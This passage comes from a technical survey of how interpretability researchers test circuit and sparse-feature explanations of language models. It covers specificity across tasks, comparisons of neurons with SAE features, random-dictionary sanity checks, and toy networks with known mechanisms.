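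The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because its dataset has only 40 sequences, and a test with little data seldom rejects anything. The measured dependence rounds to 0.001 for induction, docstring and name completion, but only induction passed. Claudia Shi's team did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

The choice of random group matters even more for sparse features, because most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt. A random sample from the whole dictionary therefore consists mainly of features whose removal changes nothing, and removing almost any group of active features will do more damage. Hu and colleagues partly compensated by using a much larger random group. Drawing the random group only from features that respond to the task's prompts would address the problem more directly.

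### The same group on other tasks

A group can beat every random group because the model needs it for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", name completion, picking an object's colour from lettered options, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

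They estimated the importance of every unit on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10 per cent for each example. A task's group consists of the units that appear in at least half of these per-example groups. *Reuse*, their measure of consistency, is the average share of a per-example group that belongs to the task's group. They then set the task's group to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their necessity score corrects for the damage that removing any group of that size would do:

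necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the task's group) / accuracy of the intact model

The random group comes from outside the task's group and has the same number of units of each type. Suppose the intact model is right 90 per cent of the time, removing the task's group reduces this to 20 per cent, and removing the random group reduces it to 75 per cent. Necessity is then (0.75 − 0.20) / 0.90 = 0.61. Without the correction for the random group, it would be (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.90 = 0.78.

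*Specificity* requires a different comparison:

specificity gap = drop on a task when its own group is off − average drop on that task when another task's group is off

A gap of 0 means that the other five groups matter to the task as much as its own group does. Li and Subramani compared whole attention heads and MLP blocks with individual MLP neurons, and ranked the units with two methods. Reuse in this table is the median over models and tasks, and the other columns are averages.

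| Units | Ranking method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

In the first row, the same heads and blocks recur across examples, and removing them does much more harm than removing a random group. But removing another task's group does almost as much harm (last column), so the result is very little evidence of how the model does this task in particular. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation instead of zeros gave a similar pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 36.1 points under integrated gradients.

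The composition of the groups explains much of this. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, and its group for addition consists of about 24 MLP blocks and no heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10 per cent for an addition example includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Removing nearly every MLP in a model will ruin almost any task. In Gemma-2-2B, the two remaining MLP blocks also can't supply a random group of the same composition, so the model's necessity scores must come from a poorly matched comparison.

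So the gap of 0.7 points shows that these groups are too coarse to distinguish tasks, but it doesn't show that the tasks rely on the same computation. With relevance patching, which puts more attention heads into the Gemma groups, the gap was about 13 points for both Gemma models and close to 0 for the other three. Changing the method also changed the groups more than changing the task did. The groups that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared on average 56 per cent of the heads and blocks that appeared in either, while the groups that the two methods found for the same task shared 23 per cent.

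Li and Subramani also separated the heads and blocks that two tasks share from those that only one of them uses, this time counting only units that appeared for every example. Removing the shared units caused the largest drop on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive units usually hurt the other tasks about as much as its own. But removing addition's exclusive units cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks, so groups of heads and blocks can sometimes be specific to one task.

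### Shared parts as reusable machinery

A lack of specificity is a fault only if different tasks should have different circuits. Li and Subramani suggest that training may instead lead a model to develop general operations, such as finding information in the prompt, and reuse them for many purposes. This would help the model with new tasks, and the shared part of the circuits would be worth studying for its own sake.

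In Llama-3.2-3B, all six groups share 17 heads and blocks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which were not analysed further. Of the three heads, one attends mainly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. Those two fit the idea of reusable machinery well, but two heads are only limited evidence.

The groups of neurons for different tasks hardly overlap, except for the two halves of ARC. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same MLP block while using different neurons inside it, so the sharing of blocks may come from counting thousands of neurons as one unit. Earlier studies took overlapping heads as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani object that this inference fails if the same components also turn up for unrelated tasks, as they did for addition and ARC.

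A large gap also needs careful interpretation. Addition is the only one of the six tasks with numerical answers, so removing neurons that merely promote numbers would damage performance on addition but not on the other tasks. Such a group would be highly specific without showing how the model adds. The gap depends on the comparison tasks, and subtraction would be a more informative comparison for addition. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge each serve as a comparison task for the other, which lowers the gap for both even if the groups correctly capture how the model answers science questions.

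### Specificity of sparse features

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, using a public dictionary of about 16,000 features after each of the 26 layers. They kept the error terms at their original values. Because most features don't respond to a given task, they ranked only those whose strength differed between the clean and the corrupted prompt. This left between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example. They drew the random groups from features that met this condition on at least one example, which excluded features that were inactive on every example.

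Here the specificity gap is a percentage of each task's original accuracy, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the points in the previous table.

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Average reuse | Specificity gap | Average size of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | at least 91% | −0.2% | about 23 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

By this test, features are about as specific as neurons. Removing a task's own features eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of accuracy on the colour task and each half of ARC. Removing another task's features reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 per cent, a large loss for features supposedly specific to a different task. Name completion and logical expressions showed no gap between the two kinds of removal, which lowers the overall average. Across the four tasks with an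 effect, the average gap is about 42 per cent.

Removing a few hundred features destroyed performance on addition even though the error terms stayed on. This makes the drops more striking, because the error terms contained 53 per cent of the variance on these prompts at one layer and reintroduced information from the intact run after every layer.

The feature groups were only slightly more consistent than the neuron groups, and most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 4 per cent for neurons and 41 per cent for features. With a larger dictionary of about 65,000 features per layer, reuse stayed the same on two of the three tasks tested and fell slightly on addition.

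In name completion, where consistency is low, the model still got every answer right without the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples. But when Li and Subramani removed each example's own top features, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from one example to the next. If so, no small fixed group of features can explain the behaviour across all names, even if a small group explains each prompt.

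These experiments remove groups but never test a group with all others removed, so they show whether the groups are necessary and specific, but not how much behaviour they would recover. The tasks also have short answers, and the models are small. Specificity might differ in a larger model with more capacity to separate tasks.

### Neurons as rival units

One argument for using features rather than neurons as units is that far fewer features can reproduce a behaviour. For subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues needed about 15 times as many neurons as features to recover half of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues reran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the gap disappears if researchers choose the right neurons and rank them well.

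Arora and colleagues first switched from the MLP's output to its activations, the longer list of neuron values inside the MLP. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to the output, and that direction usually has non-zero values in nearly every entry, so a circuit made of output entries has to include almost all of them to preserve one neuron's contribution. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives training a reason to put useful information into individual neurons. Nothing comparable applies to individual entries of the output.

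SAE features still had a small lead at this point. The second change, ranking the neurons by relevance patching instead of integrated gradients, removed it. The version of relevance patching used here corrects for gated MLPs, which compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 3 × 4 = 12 and 4 × 3 = 12, which add up to 24. Halving both contributions brings the total back to 12. Without such a correction, the estimates would grow as they pass back through the layers.

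With both changes, about 200 MLP neurons brought recovery close to 1 and complement recovery close to 0. Relevance patching also slightly improved the results for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not for those trained on the residual stream. Neurons still did better than other neuron-like units when Arora and colleagues ranked them without corrupted sentences. This matters for behaviours with no obvious counterfactual.

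The comparison, if anything, favoured the features, because the SAE circuits could include error terms as single nodes. Neurons have no error terms, so their all-on baseline is always the original model. But the candidates are only the MLP neurons, so attention keeps working even when every neuron is off. The 200 neurons therefore reproduce only the MLPs' contribution to the behaviour, not the whole computation.

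Arora and colleagues also tested the connections between neurons, which most of the feature-circuit studies did not. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they removed connections and measured how much of the behaviour survived. Recovery exceeded 80 per cent with about 100,000 connections. A diagram with that many connections is too large for a person to read, though a list of 200 neurons is not.

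The small size of the neuron circuits may also help explain the low consistency figures. Li and Subramani kept the top 10 per cent of neurons for an example in Gemma-2-2B, which is about 24,000. If a few hundred neurons account for most of the behaviour, as they do for agreement, the other 23,000 or so may be mostly noise that differs between examples. Reuse would then be low even if the important neurons were always the same. Li and Subramani found low reuse at every size they tried, but even the smallest, 1 per cent, is about 2,400 neurons.

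A similar problem affects their finding that feature groups do the same damage as neuron groups with about a tenth of the units. They took the top 10 per cent of all neurons but only the top 10 per cent of the features that responded to the prompts. This made the per-example neuron groups 8 to 22 times larger than the feature groups before any comparison between examples. The feature groups may be smaller because of this difference in definition, not because of any advantage of features.

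The remaining argument for features is that people might understand them better. The interpretability ratings in the study by Marks and colleagues favoured features, but the "neurons" in that comparison included the output entries that Arora and colleagues found to be poor units. MLP neurons can at least sometimes be meaningful. When the chat version of the Llama model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the strengths of five of the six changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

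That leaves more than 230 of the 257 neurons outside the explanation, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Feature circuits have the same problem, as the low recovery ratios of the hand-labelled circuits showed. So the agreement test no longer supports the claim that features are better units because they give smaller circuits. Arguing for features now requires evidence that their descriptions are more accurate or more useful, which a recovery ratio can't provide.

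### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers can also compare a group of features with features from a dictionary whose training was restricted. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B under three restrictions. In the first, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, stay random. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

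The four tests used SAEs with 73,728 features. *Explained variance* measures how well the whole dictionary reconstructs activations. For *interpretability*, a language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it, and another instance uses the description to predict which new texts will also activate it. *Sparse probing* checks whether the single best feature for a concept, such as a profession, can identify that concept. The *editing* test, RAVEL, tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The table gives the reported scores. Explained variance is for JumpReLU SAEs, and the other scores are for BatchTopK SAEs.

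| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probing, best single feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

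The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. Two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can become far more similar to a useful direction than a random one would be. With fully random parts, the gaps in reconstruction and editing are considerable.

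Scores also depend on which part of the SAE is random. The interpretability test depends only on when a feature is active, which is determined mainly by the encoder. The soft-frozen SAE trains its encoder freely, so a high score on this test is unsurprising. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Probing also relies on when features are active, yet the random encoder scored 0.65 there, against 0.70 for full training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

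None of the four tests leaves only a chosen group of features on and measures how much of a behaviour returns. Explained variance is measured for the whole dictionary, and the interpretability scores rate 200 randomly chosen features one at a time. Probing selects features but tests only whether they contain information about a concept, not whether the model uses that information. The editing test comes closest because it learns a mask that selects a group of features, then changes their strengths inside the model. But everything outside the group stays on, so the test measures whether the group controls one fact, not whether the group is sufficient on its own.

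The editing result still matters for recovery ratios obtained with learned masks. A search over a dictionary with random directions found groups that edited facts with a score of about 0.6, compared with a little over 0.7 for a trained dictionary. Part of a group's causal effect can therefore come from the search and the large number of directions to choose from. Repeating the recovery test on a partly random dictionary would measure that part directly. A fair comparison would use the same search and group size for both dictionaries, leave out the error terms, and score both groups against the original model.

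## Tests with known answers, and proofs

When researchers know a system's mechanism, they can check whether the right explanation gets the best score. They can't do this for GPT-2 or Gemma, because nobody knows the true mechanism behind any of their behaviours, so they can only compare a circuit's score with other scores.

### One input, two copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy X. The output is Y = A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. Switching a unit off sets it to 0.

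A suitable behaviour score is the output when X is 1 minus the output when X is 0. It is 1 for the full model and 0 with both units off, so the recovery ratios are easy to work out:

| Group | Recovery ratio | Complement recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |

All three groups recover the whole behaviour. Preferring the smallest group rules out the only one that contains the whole mechanism, and it leaves A and B tied. No rule can break this tie without favouring A or B by name, because swapping the two leaves the model unchanged.

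Interventions on single units do distinguish between the tied explanations. The explanation "only A matters" treats B as always 0, so it predicts that changing B has no effect and that the output is always 0 when A is 0. The table compares each explanation's predictions with the model's behaviour.

| Intervention | Model's output | "Only A" | "Only B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | X | X | X | X |
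| set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

"Only A" and "only B" each get two rows wrong, and "A and B" gets every row right. These interventions make the explanation *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence fits only one candidate. Complement recovery also picked out the right group because it includes the intervention in the second row, removing A and observing what B does.

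*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves more generally that, if at least one candidate explanation fits the model exactly, adding interventions to the test can rule out candidates but never admit new ones. A recovery ratio tests only one condition, in which everything outside the group is off, so many candidates may pass.

If the output is A AND B instead, both units still equal X, so the output is still X on every input. No recording of inputs, activations and outputs could distinguish the two models. But each unit alone now recovers nothing, as in the "needs both" case from the earlier table of two features. The recovery ratio therefore identifies the right group, A and B together, while complement recovery is 0 for all three groups and so cannot distinguish them. The hesitation and template features that Hu and colleagues studied came close to this case.

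These results also depend on "off" meaning 0. If the researcher switches units off by setting them to 1, the two models' results swap. A OR 1 is always 1, so A alone recovers nothing in the OR model. A AND 1 equals A, so A alone recovers everything in the AND model.

### Backups that wake up

Language models can compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of the "hydra effect", where an ablation doesn't change the behaviour because redundant pathways make up for it, much as B does for A in the OR model. Unlike B, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are mostly inactive until the regular ones are turned off.

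To see why this matters, suppose B instead copies X only when A is 0, and the output is still A OR B. B is then always 0 in the intact model. The table adds a third test, in which the researcher removes A but holds B at its value from the intact run.

| Mechanism | A alone | A removed | A removed, B held |
|---|---|---|---|
| two copies, OR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sleeping backup, OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| two copies, AND | 0 | 0 | 0 |

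Recovery and complement recovery are the same for the first two mechanisms, although the intact model uses B in only one of them. Only the third test distinguishes the two. An explanation can leave out a backup that the intact model doesn't use if it is meant to describe how the model normally works, but not if it is meant to help someone remove the behaviour.

The third test is easy here because B is the only other unit. In a large model, different backups may take over in different contexts, and finding the interventions that expose them is an open problem.

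### Searching small networks exhaustively

The OR model was designed to have a tie. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for ties in networks that had learned their own solutions. The networks were small enough to test every possible circuit.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible part of it with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer.

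They then tried to interpret each of the 85 circuits by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. A neuron's activations often allow more than one gate. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2. It computes OR if the threshold between "off" and "on" lies between 0 and 1, and AND if the threshold lies between 1 and 2. The choices multiply across neurons, so six neurons with three possible readings each would give 729 combinations. The 85 circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations each on average, or about 45,500 in total.

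Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "OR but not AND" or as "one input without the other, in either order". To test whether certain neurons carry out a step of the algorithm, researchers run the network on one input, insert those neurons' activations from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and tried only two. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

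Interventions don't always separate the candidates as they did in the OR example. In the XOR network, many candidates got a perfect score on a test made of interventions. The test scores one hypothesis at a time, so a perfect score for one doesn't rule out a perfect score for an incompatible one.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from circuits | Median explanations, starting from algorithms |
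|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The figures for circuits are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network.

The counts may, however, overstate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits that differ by a single redundant connection count as two. A circuit also counts as perfect if all its answers are right, even if its raw output is much weaker than the full network's. A recovery ratio based on the raw output would distinguish between some of the 85 circuits. Choosing the sparsest explanation would also shorten the list, but Méloux and colleagues report that this still left more than one.

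### Do tiny networks exaggerate the problem?

A network with six hidden neurons and one simple task may have far more spare capacity than a language model, relative to what it has to do. One experiment supports this worry. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute several logic gates at once, and the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A language model has to do a very large number of things with the same units, but it is also very large, and larger networks had more explanations.

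Another test used a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It has two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. The narrow end of the network alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Combining any of these with the entire wide part gives a perfect circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 too.

That argument is valid, but the part that produces the ties is about as small as the XOR network, and the task is very easy. It proves that a larger network can have many perfect circuits, but it doesn't show how many truly different mechanisms would fit a behaviour of GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why. Mahale's contradictory analyses of name completion suggest that the problem persists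 in GPT-2 small, although many of those circuits were poor.

Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two circuits both let a researcher predict and control the model, it may not matter which one is "real".

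This reply works when the explanations give the same predictions for every use people have for them. "Only A" and "only B" give the same predictions for every input, so either is good enough for predicting the intact OR model. But they differ on what happens when someone switches A off, and a person who relied on "only A" and switched off A to remove the behaviour would fail. Unlike the two versions of mechanics, circuits with equal recovery can give different predictions about interventions that nobody has tried. Anyone who accepts the pragmatic reply therefore needs to test a circuit on the kind of intervention it will be used for, and a recovery ratio is only one such test.

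Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, set a weaker goal than finding a unique explanation. Their method estimates whether two models use the same algorithm, without identifying it. It makes variants of each model by changing parts outside the circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. It then checks whether each variant's activations are closer to those of the model it came from than to those of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, this should happen about half the time, and the score is 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

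They checked this against a known answer by hand-writing six algorithms as transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. For name completion, pairs with one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within the families. This is consistent with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

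The method still needs a circuit to start with, because the circuit determines which parts the method may change. If the published circuit leaves out a backup, the variants will alter part of the mechanism.

### Networks with nothing to find

A network with random weights also provides a known answer, since it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a trained model and on many randomised copies, and counting how often a copy scores at least as well:

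p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

If a trained model beats 20 randomised copies, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this on BERT, an older language model, using a simple classifier that predicts from each layer's activations whether a film review is positive. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 randomised ones at any layer. The words of the review already carry much of the answer, and random layers pass some of it on. The classifier's success therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the model has computed it.

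The same comparison would be useful for circuits, but the recovery ratio is a poor score for it. A random model has almost no behaviour to recover, so the ratio's denominator would be close to zero. Accuracy or loss on the task would work better.

### Features built from known attributes

A trained language model offers no complete answer key, but researchers can build part of one from what they know about the prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for name completion in GPT-2 small. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. Each value of an attribute gets a feature. The feature for "the right name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all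 sentences. At each place in the known circuit, they then approximate

activation ≈ overall average + right-name feature + repeated-name feature + order feature

This is a *supervised* dictionary, because it uses labels for the attributes. Each activation has exactly three active features, whose meanings are known. Makelov and colleagues used it as a standard for judging two kinds of SAE, one trained on activations from name-completion sentences and the other on activations from ordinary web text.

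To test approximation, they replaced the activations of groups of heads with reconstructions and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They also did the reverse, keeping only the average activation and the error term, to check whether the features had missed anything useful. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. The SAEs trained on name-completion sentences were clearly worse but still usable, and those trained on web text were worse still.

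Makelov and colleagues tested control by changing a name inside the model, such as "John" to "Mary". With the supervised dictionary, this edit subtracts one feature and adds another. They got the correct result for comparison by inserting the activation from a sentence that really contained the other name. The supervised edits produced the same next word as this replacement more than 80 per cent of the time.

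Nobody knows in advance which SAE features to exchange, so an algorithm picked a few for each prompt to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm added features one at a time. It also selected them for a similar activation rather than a similar prediction. Both shortcuts could make the SAEs look worse than they are. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an edit that replaced all of it would always succeed.

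Exchanging up to six features in the SAEs trained on name-completion sentences could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, which name was right. With the web-text SAEs, edits often needed 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect, and edits that large sometimes replaced nearly the whole activation. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with random, fixed decoder directions on name-completion sentences. These did much worse than the ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences, but about as well as the web-text SAEs. The web-text SAEs' poor result matters because researchers usually train SAEs on general text.

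Newer designs did better. In the published version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) added gated and TopK SAEs and found them competitive with the supervised dictionary even when an edit changed only two features. They again trained these SAEs on name-completion sentences, and they gave the TopK version exactly three active features per activation to match the three attributes. So an SAE can learn features that are nearly as good for control as those built from labels, at least with the right data and roughly the right number of features, but the experiment doesn't show that a general-purpose SAE will do so.

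*Labels.* To test descriptions as well as features, Makelov and colleagues gave each feature the label that best matched the prompts on which it was active. They scored the match with F1, which combines two shares. Suppose a feature is active on 40 prompts, 36 of which have "Mary" as the right name, and there are 60 such prompts altogether. Its precision is 36/40 = 0.9 and its recall is 36/60 = 0.6, so

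F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72

They then tested whether the labels predict what the features do. For the SAEs trained on name-completion sentences, keeping only features with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. Edits that exchanged features selected by label worked almost as well as edits where the algorithm could select any features. So a label that accurately described when a feature was active was usually a fair guide to its effect. For web-text SAEs, edits based on labels again needed many features.

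Comparison with the supervised features also showed that the SAEs had missed information the model uses, which labelling the SAEs' features couldn't have shown. At one name-mover head, the activations contain both the right name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs learned clear features for many of the right names but few of the repeated ones. The right-name features are slightly larger, and when Makelov and colleagues artificially shrank them, more features for repeated names appeared. An SAE can therefore miss something the model uses because something larger is present in the same activation. A researcher looking for a circuit among the SAE's features would then be unable to include the missing information.

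All of this relies on knowing the right attributes, and Makelov and colleagues took theirs from years of work on one task with very uniform sentences. They stress that an SAE might divide up the same information differently and still be useful, so most of their tests don't require its features to match the supervised ones.

### Planted features

In an artificial model, researchers can decide what the features are. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model to compress 32 invented features into eight numbers. The model kept 22 features and dropped ten. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on those eight numbers and checked whether the SAEs had found the 22.

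Usually, a planted feature counts as found if some SAE feature points in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Bal also checked whether that SAE feature is ever active when the planted one is present.

| SAE | Found, out of 22 | Found but never active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 active features | 22 | 2 |
| 13 active features | 18 | 3 |

In the better SAE, the two silent matches have cosine similarities above 0.999. The toy model had stored some pairs of features in exactly opposite directions, which saves space. The SAE learned one feature for each such pair. Because an SAE feature can't have a negative strength, it responds to only one member of the pair.

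But Bal's check ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, so it treats opposite directions as a match. With the sign included, the two perfect matches would score close to −1 and would not count as found. The finding is a good reason to check signs and activity, but weaker evidence that SAEs often learn the right direction and then fail to use it. Forcing one of the silent features to a negative value strongly changed the planted feature it had missed, so a feature may still control something it can't detect.

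This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its numbers are unstable. The abstract's rate of up to 77 per cent for silent features in the worse SAE comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 best matches were silent. Bal identifies only one of those 17 as similar enough to count as found. Across three earlier runs, SAEs of the worse kind found an average of 11 per cent of the planted features, compared with 18 of 22 (82 per cent) in the later run. A small test on a public SAE for GPT-2 small found matches for 7 of 83 concepts, one of them silent, which is too few to estimate a rate.

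### Finding directions and restoring behaviour

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed on artificial data that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features. In Bal's three earlier runs, SAEs with four active features found every planted feature and those with 13 found few, yet the reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller with 13. An SAE that reconstructs well but misses the true features would still score well on recovery, because it puts nearly the right activation back into the model.

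In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found the same gap in a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active stay on for each token, so every MLP output is a weighted sum of at most eight known vectors. An SAE or transcoder should be able to find these vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained one of each on the middle layer, with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, then looked for the learned direction most similar to each known vector.

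| Dictionary | Variance unexplained | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

For comparison, the best of 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24. The SAE explained 96 per cent of the variance, but its directions were often far from the true ones, even though the true vectors would have been a perfect solution. The transcoder did better, including with other sparsity levels and other SAE designs. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because a transcoder has to imitate the computation, which leaves less room for convenient directions that the model doesn't use. The model is tiny, but the result favours transcoders for finding features that correspond to the model's own units.

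They also looked for circuits among the known neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95 per cent of that probability when all the other MLP neurons were off. When only those eleven were off, 20 per cent remained. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95 per cent, with a median of 12.

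The right circuit is unknown here, even though the neurons are known. Korznikov and colleagues searched for each circuit on the same single prompt they used to score it, and the remaining 20 per cent means that neurons outside the eleven can still partly produce "eat". Another group of about the same size might therefore score 95 per cent too, as A and B did in the OR model.
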